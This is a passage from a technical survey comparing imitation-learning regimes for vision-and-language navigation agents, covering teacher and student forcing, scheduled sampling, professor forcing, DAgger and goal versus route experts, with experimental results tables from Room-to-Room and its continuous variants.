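Anderson and colleagues also equated student forcing with one setting of scheduled sampling, a method for training models that generate text. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* as a gradual move away from teacher forcing. Before predicting each word, the model receives the true previous word with probability $\beta$, and otherwise a word from its own predictions. Training begins with $\beta = 1$, which is teacher forcing, and $\beta$ then falls along a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-shaped curve.

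Scheduled sampling doesn't change the word that the model has to predict. The pseudocode in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) uses the same loss as teacher forcing, except that some of the preceding words come from the model. If the original caption is "a dog on a beach" and the model has produced "a beach", the loss still rewards it for continuing with "on", the third word of the original.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this makes the method inconsistent: even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, it doesn't recover the true distribution of sentences. Consider sentences of two words, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with true distribution $P$ and model $Q$. When the program replaces the first word with a sample from the model, the second word still comes from the original sentence, so it has no connection with the first word that the model sees.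 The loss then pushes the model towards the overall frequency of second words, $P(x_2)$. If the model has learned the first word correctly, its best prediction for the second is a mixture:

$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \beta\, P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\beta)\, P(x_2)$$

Suppose the training data contain only "cats purr" and "dogs bark", equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the model learns that cats always purr. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the model follows "cats" with "bark" a quarter of the time. With $\beta = 0$, that rises to half the time, because the first word no longer helps predict the second. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards learning which words are common at each position and ignoring the words before them. Such a model recovers easily from mistakes only because it ignores what it has already written.

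A model trained with scheduled sampling nevertheless won an image-captioning contest in 2015. Huszár suggested that training may have stopped before reaching the bad optimum. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) accepted his objection but took the improvements from scheduled sampling as a sign that teacher forcing has a problem that needs fixing.

Results at $\beta = 0$ fit the objection. When Bengio and colleagues trained a captioning model entirely on its own samples, a standard measure of word overlap with human captions fell from 28.8 to 11.2. In Anderson and colleagues' early navigation experiments, always sampling did better than scheduled sampling. They explained that it is hard to say what the best next word is after an arbitrary beginning of a text, whereas a planner can find the shortest path to the goal from anywhere. Another possible reason is that an untrained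 captioning model picks from almost 9,000 words and a navigation agent from only six actions, so random choices at the start of training do less damage in navigation.

Student forcing and scheduled sampling choose what the model sees next in the same way, but they train it toward different targets. A direct copy of scheduled sampling in navigation would train an agent in the wrong room to turn left because the reference route turned left at step 4. Student forcing trains it to head for the goal from where it is. Bengio and colleagues mention a parsing method that similarly uses a "dynamic oracle" to adapt its targets to the model's earlier decisions. In navigation, a planner that can start from any viewpoint is a dynamic oracle.

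### What remains of the objection

A new label is correct for the agent's position, but the planner computed it from a map that the agent doesn't have. Minimising the cross-entropy loss makes the policy match how often the planner takes each action across all situations that look the same to the agent. Suppose the agent has strayed into a corridor that matches nothing in the instruction. If the planner goes left in half of such cases and right in the other half, the best policy under this loss gives each direction a probability of 0.5.

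*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between an expert's policy and the policy an agent learns by imitating it with less information. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the expert knows where the goal is but the agent can see only nearby squares. An agent that imitates the expert's average behaviour steps left or right at random until the goal comes into view. Searching one side and then the other would work better, but the expert never demonstrates this because it already knows where the goal is.

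This resembles Huszár's objection. In both cases, the correct answer depends on something hidden from the model (the original first word in text, the map in navigation), so the model learns an average. A better memory or a wider view can reduce the problem in navigation, but no improvement to a text model can reveal a word that scheduled sampling has replaced.

Another problem, even when the agent has all the information it needs, is that the planner uses the goal but not the instruction. In the ring, the planner directed the agent at E to continue through D, a viewpoint that isn't on the described route. Student forcing with such a planner therefore consistently trains the agent to reach the goal, but not necessarily to follow the instruction.

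### Mixtures of teacher and student forcing

In *Robust Navigation with Language Pretraining and Stochastic Sampling*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) criticized student forcing because the agent wastes time moving at random early in training and can stray so far that the instruction no longer applies. Their alternative, stochastic sampling, chooses at random at each step between the teacher's action and one sampled from the agent's policy. Unlike in scheduled sampling, the probability of choosing the teacher's action stays constant throughout training.

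This keeps the agent closer to the route, but the teacher continues to choose some of the moves throughout training. If a fair coin decided who chose each move, the agent would choose every move on a six-move path only 1.6% of the time, so long runs of its own mistakes would be rare in training. A constant share also fails DAgger's condition that the expert's role must fade out.

Professor forcing, the method that Lamb and colleagues proposed for text, handwriting and speech, doesn't need labels for the model's own output. The program runs the network twice, once on real sequences and once on sequences that the network generates itself. A second network, the discriminator, receives the hidden states (the network's internal activity at each step) and learns to tell which kind of run they came from. The main network trains on the usual teacher-forcing loss, plus a term that rewards it for making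 its free-running hidden states look teacher-forced:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{TF}} - \log D(\text{hidden states from the free run})$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a run was teacher-forced. The two networks have to stay roughly matched, so the discriminator affects the main network only when its accuracy is above 75% and stops learning when it passes 99%. Professor forcing avoids Huszár's objection because it predicts real words only after real words. In one language experiment, it took three times as long to train as teacher forcing.

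Professor forcing suits navigation less well than text generation. In text, making both kinds of run look alike can keep the model's writing from drifting. But an agent in the wrong room should be in a different internal state from one on the route, and professor forcing gives it no examples of how to get back. This may be why *Language-guided Navigation via Cross-Modal Grounding and Alternate Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) found that professor forcing did not improve on teacher forcing on Room-to-Room.

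Zhang and colleagues' method switches between teacher and student forcing at every update. They call the version without a discriminator alternate learning. The agent chooses either all of its moves or none of them in each update, so half of the updates use paths that are entirely its own, unlike in stochastic sampling. The full method, alternate adversarial learning, adds a discriminator similar to Lamb and colleagues'. In a teacher-forcing update, the agent learns from the reference route, and the discriminator pushes its student-forced hidden states to resemble teacher-forced ones. In a student-forcing update, the agent learns from the correct actions along its own path, and the discriminator pushes its teacher-forced hidden states to resemble student-forced ones. Zhang and colleagues aim to combine the short paths of teacher-forced agents with the higher success rate of student-forced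 ones.

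## Experiments comparing the imitation regimes

Anderson and colleagues trained the same recurrent network on Room-to-Room with low-level actions, once with teacher forcing and once with student forcing.

| Buildings | Training | Success | Oracle success | Mean error | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Teacher forcing | 27.1% | 36.7% | 8.01 m | 10.95 m |
| Seen | Student forcing | 38.6% | 52.9% | 6.01 m | 11.33 m |
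| Unseen | Teacher forcing | 19.6% | 29.1% | 8.61 m | 10.67 m |
| Unseen | Student forcing | 21.8% | 28.4% | 7.81 m | 8.39 m |

In seen buildings, student forcing leads by 11.5 points, which is over five times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) for 1,020 instructions. In unseen buildings, it leads by 2.2 points, which is slightly under two standard errors even if all 2,349 episodes count as independent tests. They aren't independent, because three instructions share each route and all the routes lie in 11 buildings.

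In unseen buildings, the student-forced agent came within 3 m of the goal (oracle success) slightly less often than the teacher-forced agent, but it was better at stopping there. It succeeded in 77% of the episodes in which it came that close, compared with 67% for the teacher-forced agent.

Practice on the agent's own paths, which should reduce exposure bias, gave only a small gain in new buildings. This suggests that the main obstacle there was something else, most likely the difficulty recognising unfamiliar rooms and objects that Anderson and colleagues suspected.

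But this doesn't show that exposure bias is harmless. The student-forced agent practised recovering from mistakes only in the 61 training buildings, and finding the way back in a new building also requires recognising what is there. The success rates could mean that few failures came from exposure bias or that the practice didn't transfer.

The large gain in seen buildings is also hard to interpret. A student-forced agent strays from the training routes, so it sees more of each building and learns to reach goals from more places. The seen validation routes run through the same buildings, so some of the gain could come from the agent's greater familiarity with those buildings.

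### Removing the images

In *Are You Looking?*, a study of how agents use vision, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) trained two panoramic agents with each regime, both with and without images. The agents were the instruction-following part of the Speaker-Follower system and Self-Monitoring, which has a better mechanism for relating words to images. Without images, an agent still had the instruction and the directions in which it could move.

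| Agent | Images | Seen: teacher forcing | Seen: student forcing | Unseen: teacher forcing | Unseen: student forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | Yes | 40.4% | 53.3% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Speaker-Follower | No | 34.1% | 29.7% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| Self-Monitoring | Yes | 44.0% | 62.8% | 32.8% | 40.5% |
| Self-Monitoring | No | 34.3% | 36.1% | 32.2% | 39.7% |

Student forcing did better in five of these eight comparisons and tied in one. Teacher forcing did better in the other two, both for Speaker-Follower without images. This agent had only the shapes of routes to match to instructions, and Hu and colleagues suggest that staying on the correct routes helped it learn how the two correspond.

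In seen buildings, student forcing beat teacher forcing by 12.9 and 18.8 points when the agents had images. Without images, it did 4.4 points worse with one agent and 1.8 points better with the other. Most of the advantage in seen buildings therefore depended on images, which is consistent with the agents having become familiar with how those buildings look. If the advantage had come from a general ability to recover from mistakes, more of it should have remained without images.

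Without images, Self-Monitoring kept nearly all of its gain from student forcing in unseen buildings (7.5 points, compared with 7.7 with images). So student forcing must have taught it something that didn't require recognising objects, perhaps when to turn round or how to judge whether it had gone far enough.

### Panoramic actions

Li and colleagues argued that episode length determines which regime works better. Early agents took up to 20 steps, whereas most routes take at most seven with panoramic actions. With fewer steps, exposure bias should hurt teacher forcing less, while student forcing can still lead the agent away from the route.

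Their experiments used stochastic sampling as the mixed regime and varied the network that encoded the agent's instructions. One version used an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with no prior training on text, and the others used the pretrained language models GPT and BERT. Zhang and colleagues later compared the regimes on their own panoramic agent, with alternate adversarial learning as the mixed regime. The table gives success rate, SPL and average path length in unseen buildings.

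| Agent | Teacher forcing | Student forcing | Mixed regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LSTM | 42%, 39, 9.9 m | 40%, 31, 13.2 m | 53%, 48, 10.7 m |
| Li and colleagues, GPT | 49%, 46, 9.4 m | 49%, 41, 13.1 m | 56%, 51, 10.8 m |
| Li and colleagues, BERT | 51%, 47, 9.6 m | 51%, 42, 13.1 m | 59%, 55, 10.1 m |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50%, 48, 9.3 m | 56%, 47, 13.6 m | 59%, 51, 12.6 m |

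In Li and colleagues' experiments, teacher forcing and student forcing, each used alone, had similar success rates in unseen buildings, but teacher forcing scored 5 to 8 points higher on SPL because its paths were shorter. In seen buildings, student forcing's success rate was 13 to 15 points higher, much as in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

The absolute scores overstate how well the agents would do with a single instruction. The BERT agent's 59% is also Li and colleagues' headline result, but Zhang and colleagues note that the agent received all three instructions for a route at once. They list its score as 49% with only one. Extra instructions can make up for a vague one, and having them may also change how much each regime matters.

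In Zhang and colleagues' own results, student forcing had a success rate 6 points higher than teacher forcing on the same kind of panoramic routes, and the SPL scores were nearly equal. This doesn't support the idea that short episodes favour teacher forcing. Hu and colleagues' Self-Monitoring agent also did better with student forcing. The number of steps may matter, but it doesn't by itself determine which method works better.

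Mixing the regimes worked best in every row. With stochastic sampling, the success rate was 7 to 11 points above the better of the two pure regimes. This method rarely lets the agent make many consecutive wrong moves, but practice at recovering from one or two may be enough on such short routes.

Zhang and colleagues' gains were smaller. Alternating between the regimes raised success from 56.2% with student forcing to 57.6%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 59.3%. Professor forcing reached 49.0%, a point below plain teacher forcing. Alternate adversarial learning also improved two existing agents, raising Speaker-Follower from 27.4% to 33.7% and Self-Monitoring from 42.6% to 44.2%. Switching regimes at every update or every few updates worked about equally well, but SPL fell when the agent stayed with one regime for longer.

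### Why student forcing lengthens paths

The student-forced panoramic agents walked about 13 m in unseen buildings, where the reference routes average 9.5 m. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their teacher-forced agent's paths were, on average, almost exactly as long as the reference routes. They concluded that the agent probably tends to stop after the usual distance, however far it is from the goal.

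Room-to-Room routes have four to six edges, so under teacher forcing, every example of stopping comes after four to six moves. An agent can therefore predict the stop action fairly well from the number of moves it has made, without recognising the goal.

Student forcing makes the number of moves a much less reliable cue for when to stop, so the agent has to rely more on what it sees. In the ring of five viewpoints, teacher forcing on the route A-B-C-D-E always trains the agent to stop after four moves. Under student forcing, an agent that moves directly from A to E learns to stop after one move. If it goes to B first, the planner sends it back through A, and it learns to stop at E after three moves.

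A student-forced agent keeps walking if it fails to recognise the goal. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues' student-forced agent took longer paths in unseen buildings (13.6 m) than in seen ones (12.4 m), while their teacher-forced agent took shorter paths in unseen buildings.

Under student forcing, the planner's labels still follow shortest paths and the loss doesn't favour detours, but the agent lacks regular experience of a complete route without mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' further claim that a student-forced agent never learns from the shortest paths is therefore only partly right.

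Even in successful episodes, the agents trained with student forcing took more detours than those trained with teacher forcing. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average ratio of shortest distance to distance walked in successful episodes. For Zhang and colleagues' agent, this ratio was 0.95 with teacher forcing and 0.83 with student forcing. For Li and colleagues' BERT agent, it was 0.92 with teacher forcing, 0.82 with student forcing and 0.93 with stochastic sampling.

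These detours matter when judging whether the agent is following the instruction. An agent told to go through the kitchen and stop by the bed could wander until it finds a bed. If that is the right bed, the episode counts as a success, and SPL penalises only the extra distance.

Anderson and colleagues' agent didn't fit the pattern. Student forcing shortened its paths in unseen buildings from 10.7 m to 8.4 m, and they don't explain why. The shorter paths aren't necessarily more direct, because an agent with low-level actions can use up its steps turning on the spot, which adds nothing to the path length.

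### Loops and wrong first moves

Ke, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Tactical Rewind* that student forcing doesn't eliminate exposure bias, although it is meant to teach an agent to recover. They showed examples in which their baseline, a Self-Monitoring agent, walked back and forth between the same places. In one, the instruction led across a living room and into a pantry, and the agent was still retracing its steps after more than 30 moves.

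Such loops could arise because the agent no longer samples its moves in evaluation. If it favours moving to Y when at viewpoint X, and to X when at viewpoint Y, it will go back and forth until a change in its memory leads it to choose a different move. Sampling would eventually break the loop even without such a change.

The evidence for loops is a few selected episodes. Ke and colleagues didn't count how often loops occur or compare the agent with a teacher-forced one, so the examples show that loops can still occur under student forcing, but not that student forcing causes them.

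Their count of first mistakes is more informative. The agent chose the wrong first action in 40% of episodes and succeeded in fewer than 30% of those, so at least 28% of all episodes began with a wrong action and ended in failure. The agent's overall failure rate in unseen buildings was 53%, so wrong first actions may account for about half of its failures. Exposure bias can't explain a wrong first action, although it may contribute to the failures that follow.

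Ke and colleagues address the problem without changing training. Their search method keeps a list of partial paths and sends the agent back to the most promising one when it is about to revisit a place. Success in unseen buildings rose from 47% to 56%, but the average path grew from 12.6 m to 21.2 m and SPL improved only from 41 to 43. The trained network could evidently distinguish better paths from worse ones to some extent, but it hadn't learned to turn back when it should.

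### Continuous environments

In the continuous version of Room-to-Room, where an average route takes about 56 actions, DAgger replaced student forcing as the usual alternative to teacher forcing. Krantz and colleagues tested it on a simple recurrent agent and on one with cross-modal attention, which focuses on the parts of the instruction and image that matter at each step. They also tested a progress monitor, which trains the agent to estimate how much of the route it has completed, and data augmentation, which adds about 150,000 paths with machine-written instructions. The table shows success rate and SPL in unseen buildings.

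| Training | Simple agent | Agent with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 20%, 18 | 23%, 22 |
| DAgger | 26%, 23 | 27%, 25 |
| Progress monitor | 17%, 15 | 21%, 19 |
| Data augmentation | 19%, 17 | 21%, 19 |
| Progress monitor and augmentation | Not tested | 24%, 22 |
| DAgger and augmentation | Not tested | 29%, 26 |
| All three | 25%, 22 | 32%, 30 |

For the simple agent, DAgger accounts for the whole improvement, since the other two additions brought no further gain. For the agent with attention, the best result was 9 points above teacher forcing. DAgger alone added 4 points, while the progress monitor and the extra data together added only 1. When the agent had already trained with both, DAgger added 8. The additions therefore reinforced each other, and there is no single correct way to divide the improvement among them.

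DAgger also gave the agents more data, adding 30,000 to 50,000 paths. The augmentation results are a rough control for this. When Krantz and colleagues used augmentation alone, it added three to five times as many paths, all of them correct routes, but slightly lowered success. DAgger therefore probably helped because of the kind of paths it added, although the machine-written instructions in the augmentation data may also have been worse than human ones.

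Irshad and colleagues retrained both of these agents, versions of both with an added map of the surroundings, and their own agent, SASRA. DAgger raised success by 2 to 9 points in seen buildings but only by 1 to 3 in unseen ones. Gains of a point or two over 1,839 episodes could be due to chance, though all five agents improved. SASRA gained the most in seen buildings, rising from 27% to 36%, which Irshad and colleagues present as evidence that addressing exposure bias matters. In unseen buildings, it rose only from 22% to 24%. Its design made more difference there than DAgger did, since it scored 3 to 6 points higher than the other agents under teacher forcing.

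Three rounds may have been too few, since the expert was still choosing about 42% of the actions ($0.75^3$) when training stopped. Over 56 actions, the agent would almost never have acted alone for long, so its training paths were still quite different from those it would take in use.

The effect was much larger in a third experiment. *Weakly-Supervised Multi-Granularity Map Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) replaced DAgger with teacher forcing in the second stage of training an agent that builds a detailed map as it moves. Success in unseen buildings fell from 38.9% with DAgger to 24.6% with teacher forcing, and oracle success fell from 47.6% to 30.0%. Average path length fell from 10.0 m to 7.9 m.

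Longer paths mean something different in the continuous environment than in the panoramic experiments. The teacher-forced agent's paths were shorter than the reference routes, which average 9.9 m, because it was stopping too soon or getting stuck. DAgger brought its path length close to that average. An agent on a graph can't bump into anything, but in the continuous environment it can get caught on furniture or a door frame. Reference routes don't show how to get free, so the expert needs an agent that chooses its own moves to produce those examples for labeling.

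### DAgger in large models

Navigation agents built on large vision-language models still gain from DAgger, even though they start with much more general knowledge of what rooms and objects look like. *SimpleVLN* (2026) added training data to a four-billion-parameter model one source at a time and tested the model on R2R-CE and RxR-CE, the continuous version of the Room-across-Room dataset. RxR-CE has longer routes, averaging 15.2 m, and instructions of about 120 words (An, Wang and colleagues, *ETPNav*, 2023).

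| Training data | R2R-CE success, SPL | RxR-CE success, SPL | RxR-CE nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R only | 53.6%, 48.1 | 50.3%, 42.0 | 57.6 |
| Adding RxR | 56.7%, 51.3 | 54.5%, 46.7 | 62.4 |
| Adding ScaleVLN | 57.9%, 50.9 | 55.3%, 48.1 | 63.6 |
| Adding DAgger | 65.4%, 58.8 | 63.4%, 54.1 | 66.5 |

Adding ScaleVLN, a large collection of additional expert paths, raised success by only about a point on each benchmark. DAgger data then added 7.5 and 8.1 points. Labels on the model's own paths were therefore still helping after more expert demonstrations had almost stopped doing so, as one would expect if exposure bias were still substantially reducing success. The nDTW score, given here on a scale of 0 to 100, improved by 2.9 points, so the model also stayed closer to the described routes, though part of that gain could come from getting further along them.

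Wang and colleagues report similar figures for PanoVLN. With the model held fixed, DAgger data raised success by 5.3 points on R2R-CE and 7.0 on RxR-CE. Another dataset, built around important decisions along a route, added a further 3.4 and 3.9 points. In both PanoVLN and *SimpleVLN*, the DAgger data was added to the existing data, so the final models also trained on more examples.

The benefit has limits. *NaVid* (2024), which introduced an early agent of this type, reports that DAgger samples improved its results. But in a test of different amounts of navigation data, performance improved only minimally as the total grew from 330,000 samples to 510,000, the stage at which the DAgger data was added.

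Researchers have also come to use the term DAgger more loosely. *StreamVLN* (2025) uses a trained seven-billion-parameter model to collect paths, then trains it for one more pass on a mixture of navigation data and general image and video data. According to *Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), StreamVLN lets the model choose the moves and calls in the expert only when the model has strayed too far from the reference route. Until then, the training labels can include the model's own wrong actions, so it may learn to repeat them. The 2026 method instead goes back and labels every place the model visited with the expert's actions, as DAgger originally required.

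Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collect recovery data for *ReflectVLN* only from the model's failures. They run the model once through the training tasks, and when it misses the goal or strays badly, a planner with the map computes a way to recover. Another model describes the correction in words, and a checking program repairs or discards descriptions that don't match the planner's steps. These corrections make up about 100,000 of the system's 1.6 million training samples. ReflectVLN succeeds in 62.8% of unseen R2R-CE episodes, but its ablations test other parts of the design, so they don't show how much the recovery data contributed.

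### Episode length and the winning regime

DAgger beat teacher forcing in every continuous experiment, while the panoramic results were mixed. This fits Li and colleagues' claim that long episodes favour training on the agent's own paths. But none of these experiments trained the same model with both kinds of action under both regimes. The continuous experiments also used DAgger instead of student forcing and added collisions, which are unrelated to the number of steps.

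Agents like ETPNav could help separate these explanations. ETPNav moves through continuous environments, but it chooses among predicted waypoints and leaves turning and walking to a controller, so it makes at most 15 decisions in an R2R-CE episode. An and colleagues train it by gradually shifting from teacher forcing to student forcing. If teacher forcing did as well for such an agent, the number of decisions would be the likelier explanation, whereas if it did much worse, the continuous setting itself would be the likelier one.

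The table shows which regime had the best success rate in unseen buildings. Episode lengths in continuous environments are counted in low-level actions, although some newer models predict several actions at once.

| Experiment | Action space | Steps on a typical route | Winner and margin | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Low-level, on a graph | About 13 | Student forcing, 2.2 points | Margin close to chance |
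| Li and colleagues | Panoramic | About 6 | Mixed regime, 7 to 11 points over the better pure one | Three instructions at once |
| Hu and colleagues, with images | Panoramic | About 6 | Student forcing by 7.7 points for one agent, a tie for the other | Version of each agent chosen by its score in seen buildings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Panoramic | About 6 | Mixed regime, 3.1 points over student forcing | Discriminator added as well |
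| Krantz and colleagues | Continuous | About 56 | DAgger, 4 to 8 points | More paths, and training stopped at the best score in unseen buildings |
| Irshad and colleagues | Continuous | About 56 | DAgger, 1 to 3 points | Only three rounds |
| *Weakly-Supervised Multi-Granularity Map Learning* | Continuous | About 56 | DAgger, 14.3 points | One agent design |
| PanoVLN and *SimpleVLN* | Continuous | About 56 | DAgger, 5.3 and 7.5 points on R2R-CE | More training data |

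None of the reported comparisons gives the spread over repeated training runs, and the same agent's score can differ considerably between laboratories. Without data augmentation, the Speaker-Follower agent succeeded in 27.4% of unseen episodes in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 29.0% in Hu and colleagues' and 32% in Li and colleagues'. Krantz and colleagues' simple agent reached 26% with DAgger, but only 19% when Irshad and colleagues retrained it, and this 7-point gap is larger than most of the differences between regimes in the table. Irshad and colleagues retrained every agent on one version of the simulator because the hardware and the simulator version can both change the results.

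## What to teach an agent that has left the described route

Under teacher forcing on Room-to-Room, the agent never leaves the reference route, which is also the shortest path to the goal, so there is no need to define a correction. Once the agent chooses its own moves, the expert has to label places that the instruction doesn't describe, and the right label depends on whether the correction is meant to teach the agent to reach the goal or to follow the route. A goal expert directs the agent along the shortest path to the goal, whereas a route expert directs it back to the reference route and then along it.

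In the ring of five viewpoints, where the instruction describes the long way round from A to E, these experts disagree at A and B. At A, the goal expert's label is to go straight to E, and the route expert's is to go to B. If the agent follows the instruction to B, the goal expert's label is to go back to A, and the route expert's is to continue to C. A goal expert therefore penalises the agent for following the instruction at the two viewpoints where the choice of route matters.

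On real Room-to-Room routes, the two experts differ only after the agent has strayed, and even then they often still agree. For example, if the agent has walked into a room with one door, both experts label going back out as the correct action. They differ when the agent can reach the goal another way from where it is.

Goal experts are still in use. The planner in the navigation system *GN0* (2026) uses the fixed endpoint as its destination when it labels DAgger data for instruction-following tasks.

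### When the instruction describes nothing ahead

Li and colleagues object to student forcing because the agent can stray too far for the instruction to apply. This is a problem for both experts. If the instruction is to walk past the piano into the kitchen but the agent has ended up in a bathroom, a goal expert may lead it to the kitchen without passing the piano. A route expert eventually leads the agent back to where the instruction applies, but the agent first has to notice that it is lost and remember which part of the instruction it had reached.

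Current agents seem to be bad at telling when they have left the route. *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 failed episodes of NaVIDA, a navigation agent built on a vision-language model. The researchers split each instruction into steps and used the model's attention to estimate which step it was relying on. In failed episodes, the agent had covered an average of 18% of the distance to the goal when its attention reached the end of the instruction, compared with 80% in successful ones. Replacing recent off-route images with plain grey ones moved attention back to earlier steps in over 91% of tests. Hou and colleagues conclude that the agent mistakes what it sees off the route for progress along it. But they replaced only off-route images, so greying out any recent images might have had a similar effect.

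They apply their remedy after training. When the agent tries to stop and a detector predicts failure, the program deletes the older part of the agent's visual history and lets the agent continue. This raised NaVIDA's success in unseen R2R-CE buildings from 61.4% to 67.0%. Overriding the stop without deleting anything raised it only to 63.3%. Much of the gain therefore came from the deletion, which gets the agent to return to an earlier part of the instruction.

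### Language-aligned waypoints

Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, compared a route expert directly with a goal expert. Their label for an agent at position $x_t$ is:

$$a^* = g(x_t, \phi(x_t, W))$$

$W$ is a set of waypoints along the reference route, $\phi(x_t, W)$ is the waypoint nearest to the agent, and $g(x, w)$ is the first action on the shortest path from $x$ to $w$. If the agent is already on a waypoint, the nearest waypoint is its own position, so the expert has to aim for the next one. The goal expert is the special case in which $W$ contains only the goal.

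The formula uses the agent's position but not its history. If the agent in the ring takes the shortcut from A to E, it is then on the last waypoint, so the label is to stop, as it would be with a goal expert. The route expert gives the correct label at A, but its label at E is the same whether or not the agent skipped B, C and D.

Raychaudhuri and colleagues trained Krantz and colleagues' continuous agent with attention in two stages, first with teacher forcing on about 150,000 paths with machine-written instructions, then with DAgger on the 4,475 original training paths. The chosen expert supplied the labels in both stages. Besides the usual scores, they measured waypoint accuracy, the share of the route's waypoints that the agent passes within 0.5 m.

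| Buildings | Expert | Success | SPL | nDTW | Waypoint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Goal | 34% | 32 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Seen | Route | 40% | 37 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Unseen | Goal | 29% | 27 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Unseen | Route | 35% | 31 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The route expert did better on every measure, including success, which depends only on the goal. The baseline doesn't seem weak, since Krantz and colleagues also reported 29% for this agent with DAgger and augmented data.

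The waypoints in the table are the camera positions along each original Room-to-Room route, about six in total. Raychaudhuri and colleagues also varied the number of waypoints. Success in unseen buildings was 33% with two waypoints, 34% with four, 33% with fifteen and 32% with one every 0.25 m. All four settings beat the goal expert, so a rough outline of the route seems to be enough. In seen buildings, the same settings gave 39%, 35%, 34% and 37%. There is no obvious reason for fifteen waypoints to do worse than both two waypoints and one every 0.25 m, so these differences probably come largely from chance variation between training runs.

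Combining the experts didn't help. Raychaudhuri and colleagues first trained the agent on goal labels with teacher forcing, then tried three versions of the DAgger stage. Success in unseen buildings was 32% with route labels only, 32% when each label came from one of the two experts at random, and 27% when training summed the two losses. The last version did worse than using the goal expert throughout, which fits the idea that the labels conflict. At B in the ring, the policy that minimises the combined loss gives A and C a probability of 0.5 each.

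### What explains the gain

Only about 6% of R2R-CE episodes had a reference route that clearly differed from the shortest path (nDTW below 0.8). Success in unseen buildings rose by six points with the route expert. If those episodes were equally common in the unseen buildings and accounted for the whole gain, nearly all of them would have had to change from failures to successes. The route expert's advantage was larger on such episodes, but most of the overall gain must have come from routes on which the two experts largely agree.

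One explanation is that the experts still give different labels once the agent has strayed. The shortest path from its new position to the goal may lead through rooms that the agent has never seen and the instruction doesn't mention, so only a planner with the map could choose it. The way back to the route is often the way the agent came, which is in its memory. Route labels should then be easier to predict from the information available to the agent, which would narrow the imitation gap between agent and planner. Returning to the route also brings the agent back to the landmarks in the instruction. Both effects could raise success even when the described route is the shortest one.

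The six-point difference could also be due to chance. It is about four standard errors for 1,839 episodes, but that calculation ignores variation between training runs, which the waypoint experiment suggests is large. On the separate test set, the two agents tied at 28% success and an SPL of 25, although the route-trained agent came near the goal slightly more often (38% compared with 36%). The test server didn't report nDTW, so we don't know whether the route-trained agent stayed closer to the route there.

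### Routes that aren't shortest paths

The choice of expert should matter more on datasets whose routes deliberately avoid the shortest path. Raychaudhuri and colleagues tested this on the English part of RxR-CE, using teacher forcing without DAgger. In unseen buildings, the goal expert gave 6% success, an nDTW of 0.36 and a waypoint accuracy of 0.27. The route expert with closely spaced waypoints gave 8% success, an nDTW of 0.38 and a waypoint accuracy of 0.33. With waypoints only at camera positions, success rose to 10%, but waypoint accuracy was just 0.28. The route expert again did better, but the agents walked only about 4 m on average, while RxR-CE routes average 15 m, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agents would have followed the rest of the route.

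Kurita and Cho (2020), in *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule*, had already used a route expert on Room-for-Room (R4R), the dataset that Jain and colleagues made by joining Room-to-Room routes. If the agent is on the route, the expert points to the next place along it. The expert counts visits because an R4R route can pass through the same place twice. If the agent has strayed, the expert picks a temporary goal on the route, with restrictions that keep the agent from skipping far ahead. During training, the agent chose its own move a third of the time.

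They trained a standard agent and a "generative" one, which picks the action that makes the instruction most probable. The table compares teacher forcing with the route expert in unseen buildings.

| Agent | Training | Success | CLS | nDTW | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Teacher forcing | 17.2% | 0.446 | 0.305 | 20.0 m |
| Standard | Route expert | 21.1% | 0.385 | 0.282 | 29.2 m |
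| Generative | Teacher forcing | 19.3% | 0.479 | 0.325 | 19.7 m |
| Generative | Route expert | 25.5% | 0.471 | 0.348 | 22.8 m |

In unseen buildings, the standard agent trained with the route expert reached the goal more often but followed the described route less closely. It walked 9 m further, perhaps because it had learned to keep looking for the route but couldn't recognise it. In seen buildings, the route expert improved both success and CLS for both agents. Kurita and Cho didn't include a goal expert, so these results concern practice on the agent's own paths. Labels pointing to the route don't guarantee that the agent will stay on it in a new building.

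In *A New Path*, Kamath, Anderson and colleagues (2022) switched between the two experts. If the reference route is a shortest path, their expert recalculates the shortest path to the goal from wherever the agent is. Otherwise, it leads the agent back to the nearest point on the route. They first trained their agent, MARVAL, on 4.2 million instructions, nearly all of them machine-written. Adding DAgger with this expert then raised success in unseen buildings from 63.7% to 64.8% on RxR and from 63.0% to 64.8% on Room-to-Room. On RxR, nDTW rose only from 70.6 to 70.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. After so much practice on correct routes, the agent had little to gain from correction, at least on a graph, where it can't get stuck.

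### Rewriting the instruction to fit the path

Two systems from 2026 deal with the mismatch in other ways. Φ-Nav writes a new instruction for the path the agent took, while BudVLN returns the agent to a point before its mistake and keeps the original instruction. Suppose a side room, F, opens off B in the ring. The instruction describes A-B-C-D-E, but the agent walks A-B-F and stops.

| Method | Instruction | What the agent learns |
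|---|---|---|
| Goal expert | Original | From F, go back to B, then through A to E |
| Route expert | Original | From F, go back to B, then through C and D to E |
| Hindsight instruction | New, describing A-B-F | From A, go to B, then to F, and stop |
| Retrospective Rectification | Original | From B, having come from A, go through C and D to E |

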